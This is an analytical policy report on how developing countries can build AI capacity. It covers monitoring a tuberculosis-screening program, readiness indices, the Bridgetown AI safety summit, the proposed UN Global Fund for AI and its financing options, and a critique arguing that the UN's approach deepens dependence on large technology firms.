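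Before signing, the radiologist tries the program on old X-rays. After that, one clinic can have the program score each new image for a few months without anyone acting on the scores. This can reveal problems that tests on old images can't, such as a machine that saves files in the wrong format or a connection that fails every afternoon.

Monitoring is harder than it sounds. If the program just meets the WHO's targets, it flags 108 of the 120 patients with tuberculosis and misses 12, and it clears about 8,300 patients in all. The obvious check is for the radiologist to reread 500 of the cleared images at random. On average, such a sample would contain

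500 × 12 ÷ 8,328 = 0.7

missed cases. If the program got much worse and missed 36 patients, the sample would contain about two. The radiologist could hardly tell the difference.

It works better to start from confirmed cases. Whenever the laboratory confirms tuberculosis, however the patient came to be tested, a clerk looks up the score the program gave that patient's X-ray. The ministry then learns about most of the 120 cases, although it will never hear of patients who were missed and didn't come back. The check costs very little, but it works only if the clinics and the laboratory use the same patient number. Many health systems don't have a shared number, and adding compute won't create one.

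The ministry should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the program. About 30 confirmed cases come in each quarter. If the program flags only 24 of them, its rate is 80%, well below the 90% target. But a program that really meets the target would do this badly in about one quarter in fourteen, so the result is a good reason to investigate and have the radiologist read more images in the meantime. If the program flags only 96 of 120 cases over a year, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

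Withdrawing an AI tool is realistic only if staff can still work without it. In a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it for some patients, and in 22% of those done without it afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the study doesn't prove that AI weakened the doctors' skills. It is still a good reason for the island's radiologist to keep reading some images without seeing the AI's score.

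Patients need somewhere to complain, preferably outside the department that bought the AI program. Someone also has to read the complaints together, because six missed diagnoses at the same clinic suggest a fault that would look like bad luck in a single case.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automated government decisions can go badly wrong even in a rich country with a professional civil service. The government used computers to spread a welfare recipient's yearly income evenly over the year, and demanded money back if the average didn't match what the person had reported every two weeks, so anyone with irregular work could seem to owe a debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this would be unlawful without new legislation. From 2017 a tribunal member threw out several debts, but the government did not appeal, the decisions were not made public, and the scheme continued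 until late 2019. The government later agreed to refund about A$721 million for 470,000 debts. More AI expertise would not have prevented the harm, because the system used simple arithmetic and nobody with the power to stop it was willing to do so.

### Measuring readiness

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation, published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023. A team in the country being assessed answers a long set of questions about law, society, the economy, science and education, and technology. It consults officials, companies and civil society, then writes a report with recommendations. UNESCO doesn't rank the countries. The assessment can uncover problems a minister needs to know about, such as a data protection office with no technical staff. Its quality depends on how candid the local team can safely be, and the results are hard to compare between countries.

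The 2024 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, scored 188 governments from 0 to 100 using 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Most of the figures come from existing databases, so the index is cheap to produce and covers countries that have never assessed themselves.

It also shows what can go wrong with a single score. One of the four parts of the government group is called "vision", and it depends on whether the country has a national AI strategy. A government that goes from no strategy to a published one gains 100 points on that part, so it gains 25 points for the group and

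25 ÷ 3 = 8.3

points overall. A government could therefore climb well up the table by publishing a document, without training anyone or improving any service.

A high score on an AI readiness index doesn't necessarily predict benefit. Rich countries score well and also have better hospitals, faster internet and more people who use AI, so scores and benefits would rise together even if the index measured nothing but wealth. Developed countries also score higher on UNCTAD's index of readiness for frontier technologies. A fair test would compare countries with similar incomes and check whether those that scored higher several years ago have since improved their services faster. Neither UNESCO's method nor the Oxford Insights index rests on such a test, so both are more useful as checklists than as forecasts.

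### What a national strategy shows

Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the July report. The figure comes from UNCTAD's 2025 report, which counted strategies up to the end of 2023, when about two-thirds of developed countries had one. Several developing countries have published strategies since, including Kenya in March 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

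A strategy shows that a government has discussed AI and agreed on a text. This is useful because ministries that buy separately may otherwise pay several times for the same thing, and donors often ask to see a plan. But the strategy may have no budget. UNCTAD's *Preparing to seize artificial intelligence opportunities with strategic national policies* (2025) says that successful policies combine high-level direction with concrete actions in key sectors. A quick check is whether the strategy names an agency, a sum of money and a deadline, and requires a report on what happened. The OECD figures mentioned earlier suggest that much can be missing even in rich countries, where far more governments have a body responsible for AI than require a risk assessment.

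A country can build AI capacity before it has a strategy. The South African team described earlier built its speech collection while the government was still drafting its AI policy. That work would not appear in a count of strategies.

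## Who pays for AI capacity and who sets the terms

The South African team could start recording before its government had an AI policy, but African Next Voices, the project it belongs to, depended on money from the Gates Foundation and Meta. The steps the Panel favours are cheap compared with training a frontier model, but many governments still need outside funding for them, and funders usually set conditions. Ministers, officials and companies discussed both problems at a summit in Barbados the day after the Panel published the brief.

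### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that more than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The agenda excluded military uses of AI.

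The hosts did not plan to negotiate a text, so the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity is a non-binding appeal. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, which would give every country a basic level of computing power, but Xinhua doesn't say whether the Call includes this proposal.

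Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill told reporters before the summit. He wants countries to use the framework to build up their own safety institutions. To show how far some have to go, he cited a World Bank figure that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents, while low-income countries have six.

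These are all requests. UN officials had said they expected pledges, but Xinhua's reports on the summit include no pledged sums and no host or budget for the GPU pools. At the price in the earlier example, a pool of 500 GPUs would cost $20 million over four years, which a single large foundation could pay.

### How the summit's requests compare with the brief

| Subject | The brief | The summit |
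|---|---|---|
| Investment | Data has the highest reuse value and gets the least money | The Call asks for more investment in AI capacity generally |
| Computing power | Countries need an amount that suits the job, and can rent it | Participants proposed regional GPU pools |
| Testing | Countries can build evaluation sets with native speakers | Guterres wanted every country to be able to test AI in local conditions |
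| Frontier models | Countries should have guardrails in place before and during use | Participants wanted an international initiative to keep the models under human control |
| Routes | Countries can use, adapt or build | Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms |

The brief and the Call agree on most subjects, but the brief is more specific about money. The Panel singles out data as the neglected investment and testing as the cheapest useful step. The Call, as reported, contains no such ranking, so a government could respond to it by paying for a large data centre while ignoring the brief completely.

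The Panel emphasises risks that a country can avoid through its own choices, while much of the summit was about dangers from abroad that a country cannot prevent through its choice of systems.

None of this shows that the brief influenced the Call. The brief came out only a day before the Call, and a draft of the Call may well have existed by then. Members of the Panel were on the list of expected participants, and Gill, who promoted the summit, also heads the office that coordinates the Panel's Secretariat, so the same people could easily have brought the same ideas to both documents.

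### Responses to the brief

Guterres gave the clearest public response. In his opening remarks, he used the brief to argue that countries should test AI in their own languages because such tests show where systems "fall short or are unsafe", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He added that models still perform "far worse" in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. This claim is too strong for the best models in Swahili or Yoruba, at least on exam questions, but it may well be right for the creoles, which the large benchmarks mostly leave out.

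Responses to the brief itself are hard to find outside the UN, and press reports mostly relay its findings. Finland's government commented on the summit, where its minister Lulu Ranne welcomed the attention to a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. A finance ministry's response would be more informative, because the brief's main practical advice is about how to divide a budget.

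### The proposed Global Fund

The largest proposal for funding AI capacity, a global fund, predates the Panel. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which also proposed the Panel, recommended the fund in its September 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Member states then asked Secretary-General Guterres for voluntary financing options, and he responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

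At the Bridgetown press conference, Guterres said that the General Assembly had proposed the fund. Verum Signal's fact-checking page *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) corrects this, stating that he had proposed it to the Assembly. A proposal from the Secretary-General doesn't commit any government to pay.

Guterres divides the needs into two groups. The first is computing power (with the electricity and internet connections it requires), datasets, models and skills. The second is a national strategy and international cooperation. He also sorts countries into five tiers. In tier 0, the power supply is unreliable, usable data is scarce and hardly anyone has AI expertise. Countries in tier 4 train large models themselves.

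The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and some countries in tier 1, where private investors see too little chance of profit. Its goal is a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning enough machines, data and trained people to try out AI in public services and write sensible rules for it. Guterres put the initial cost at $1 billion to $3 billion and thought this could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. At Bridgetown he gave only the $3 billion figure.

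Governments and foundations would pay into a common fund. A country would submit a plan, and independent experts would assess it. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would guide operations. The fund could then pay in instalments as the country reached agreed milestones. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Unlike the Global Fund, the AI fund could be set up to close once it had met its goals.

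Much depends on the choice of milestones. For a related scheme, the 2025 United Nations report suggests installing a minimum amount of computing infrastructure, training a set number of professionals or writing a national strategy by a certain date. The Panel now says that measures of this kind are incomplete. A country could meet all three milestones and still have nobody who can tell whether its hospital software works. The report also doesn't list testing as a separate need, though the Panel considers it the cheapest step. A better milestone would be a published test of one public service in the main local languages, repeated a year later.

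### What $3 billion would buy

The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund split its money equally among them, $1 billion would give each about $11 million, and $3 billion about $33 million. Either amount would be too small for a serious attempt at a frontier model but would pay for a lot on the Panel's cheaper routes.

At the prices in earlier sections, 50 GPUs would cost $2 million over four years. Recording 150 hours of speech in each of 20 languages would cost about $730,000. Ten engineers and evaluators, each paid $40,000 a year, would cost $1.6 million over the same four years. The total is about $4.3 million, well under half of the smaller grant. Electricity, internet connections and training would quickly use up the rest in a tier 0 country, but the target is realistic for the fund's purpose.

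Raising the money is harder. Guterres has said that the target is less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, in a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. This is true of the largest companies, but it shows only that they could afford to pay.

One of his suggestions is that big technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions, roughly what the world spends on online shopping in a year. The 2025 report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and several other countries imposed that charge by law, whereas a company that donates voluntarily can stop whenever its profits fall.

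Another suggestion is to borrow against donors' promises, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Suppose donors promise $100 million a year for 15 years. If investors want 4% interest, bonds backed by that promise would raise

100 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.04 = 1,112

or about $1.1 billion immediately. Donors would eventually pay $1.5 billion, and nearly $400 million of it would go on interest. That can be well worth it for a vaccine, because a child who gets it this year may otherwise die. It makes much less sense for GPUs, which would be obsolete long before donors had finished paying for them. Guterres considers the bonds particularly suitable for data centres, but that is true only of the buildings and power lines.

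A creditor could also cancel part of a poor country's debt if the country promises to spend the same amount on AI capacity. The government would spend as much as before, though more of the money might stay in the country. This helps only a government that would otherwise have repaid the debt. A government about to default couldn't afford the AI spending either.

It is unclear how much money, if any, donors had pledged to the fund by early December 2026. On 23 November Guterres still called it "proposed" and said it was "aiming at" $3 billion, which suggests he had no total to announce. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund.

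### Other sources of money

Large funding announcements can overstate how much money is available. In early 2025 an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund. The 2025 United Nations report warns that several announcements from this period did not clearly identify the source of the money. It adds that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent schemes.

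Money that does arrive comes with different conditions depending on who provides it:

| Source | Usually pays for | Usually asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Development banks | Power, internet cables, data centres, large government systems | Repayment, competitive tenders, environmental and social checks |
| Foundations | Datasets, research, trials in health and farming | Work on the foundation's priorities, often with open publication |
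| Companies | Cloud credits, courses, data centres | Customers, staff, access to the market |
| Donor governments | Training, advice, research, exports by their own firms | Reports on results, sometimes purchases from those firms |

A development bank can lend far more than a foundation gives, but the borrower has to repay the loan, often in dollars. Improving a maternity clinic doesn't bring in dollars, so loans suit infrastructure that many customers will pay to use. Guterres likewise expects development finance to become more useful once a country is past the lowest tiers.

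Foundations pay for much of the data that companies and banks neglect, as with African Next Voices, but their priorities can change. A three-year grant may produce a good speech collection and leave nobody to correct it in the fourth year. A government could ask for a smaller first grant in return for several years of maintenance.

Companies often give things that cost them little. A cloud company with idle machines, for example, can offer $1 million in credits for much less than $1 million. Users can learn a great deal for free, but they build their systems around one supplier's tools. If a rival would charge $100,000 a year for the same service and switching would cost $60,000, the original supplier can charge up to $120,000 a year over a three-year contract before the customer would save by leaving. If an open model and portable software cut the switching cost to $6,000, that limit falls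 to $102,000.

Some donor governments pay for expertise. Germany's development agency, for example, trains officials to write guidelines for procuring AI and to assess AI's effects. According to the 2025 report, over 87% of the graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This is very unlikely to be literally true, because a national strategy is the work of a whole government. The figure also does not measure whether services improved.

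Other governments want to help their own industries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote packages of American chips, models and software abroad, with support from federal lenders. China's Export-Import Bank has usually required borrowers on its concessional terms to buy at least half of the goods and services from China. Such finance may be cheap, but the lender has already chosen the technology, contrary to the Panel's rule that the technology should follow from the problem.

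Countries can also help one another without much money. A laboratory in Rwanda, for example, may have more useful advice about coping with unreliable electricity than one in California. By the time of India's AI summit in February 2026, 14 countries, including Kenya, Brazil, China, Rwanda, and Trinidad and Tobago, had nominated institutions for a UN-linked network on AI capacity, according to Digital Watch.

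### Who takes part in making the rules

The countries that need the money have had little say in how the world governs AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

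That is 61% of the UN's members, but the figure is from September 2024 and depends on which initiatives the Advisory Body chose. Two of them were statements by the G7 and the G20, which most countries could not have joined. The figure also counts only signatures, and a country can sign a declaration without influencing its text.

More countries have taken part since then. Guterres said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never joined any discussion on AI before. He can't have meant this literally, since every member state has a seat in the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The Advisory Body's 118 is also a separate count, so subtracting 111 from it doesn't give the number of countries still left out.

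A seat at a meeting doesn't give a country much power over a supplier. Mottley said at the summit that her government should have, as a condition of the sale, a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. Such a clause would help if an agent went wrong inside a government network, but not if a supplier withdrew models that customers wanted to keep, as happened in June 2026.

Barbados has about 280,000 people, so a large AI company could decline the condition. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed stronger pressure in a video message. He wants countries to admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies accept the Paris Call, a set of safety principles he had launched earlier that month. The European Union could try this because few companies would give up its customers. Small states would have to act together. Leaders of the Caribbean Community, a regional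 bloc, have agreed to set up a commission to advise on AI policy, according to Verum Signal. The commission could begin with a standard contract that includes Mottley's clause.

### The argument that UN policy deepens dependence

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, makes the main political case against the UN's approach. He is a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada who has traced the UN's publications on AI governance since 2019. He argues that the UN has treated the spread of AI as inevitable and as a condition of development, and that it asks how more countries can join the AI economy but seldom whether they should, or who should control it.

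McNeil argues that spreading AI and reducing the concentration of power are different goals, and that the UN acts as if one policy could achieve both. He says the Panel warned in July that a few firms and countries control AI, but also wants AI to spread quickly in health, education and farming. Quick adoption requires infrastructure, he argues, and private companies have most of the money and expertise to supply it, so they gain customers as more countries adopt AI.

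He applies the same reasoning to the Global Fund. If technology companies contribute computing time, models and training, poorer countries may get more AI but also become more dependent on those companies. The 2025 United Nations report supports him more strongly than anything he quotes. It suggests that companies charge only what a service costs them, or less than the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools", and it describes neglected regions as future markets. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the Global South. Smith may sincerely believe this, but Microsoft would also profit from that faster spread.

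McNeil is less fair to the Panel when he says it proposed the Global Fund in response. Guterres published the proposal for the fund the month before the General Assembly created the Panel. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the Panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which also explains why the Panel didn't recommend the reforms McNeil wants. He says these reforms should redistribute control over computing power, data and talent, but he doesn't specify them or say who could enforce them.

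### How far the brief answers him

The brief addresses part of the objection McNeil raised four months earlier. The Panel argues that access alone doesn't ensure benefits, so it doesn't treat adoption as development. Gill had conceded in July that AI can "leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind", according to the United Nations.

Local data, open models and local tests make it easier for a ministry to leave a supplier, because it doesn't need to start again with the next one. A government that can switch depends much less on its supplier. In the pricing example above, having these three things lowers the supplier's limit from $120,000 towards $102,000.

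But the answer doesn't cover the chips or the next open model, which in most cases will still come from foreign companies. Local data released under an open licence can even strengthen the largest of these companies.

The brief also doesn't give poorer countries any say in what the leading companies build. A good Swahili test can persuade a company to improve its models' Swahili, but it can't make the company train a model more slowly or share the profits. On this larger question, McNeil is right that helping countries become better customers leaves the distribution of power mostly unchanged.

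Refusing to adopt AI would not change that distribution either, and it could leave a clinic that has no radiologist without software that finds tuberculosis. It is more practical to ask what rules should apply to the money. The Global Fund could favor cash grants over credits, let each country choose its supplier, and accept donated computing time only for systems the country can move elsewhere. Companies would then have less reason to contribute, so the fund would need more from governments and foundations.
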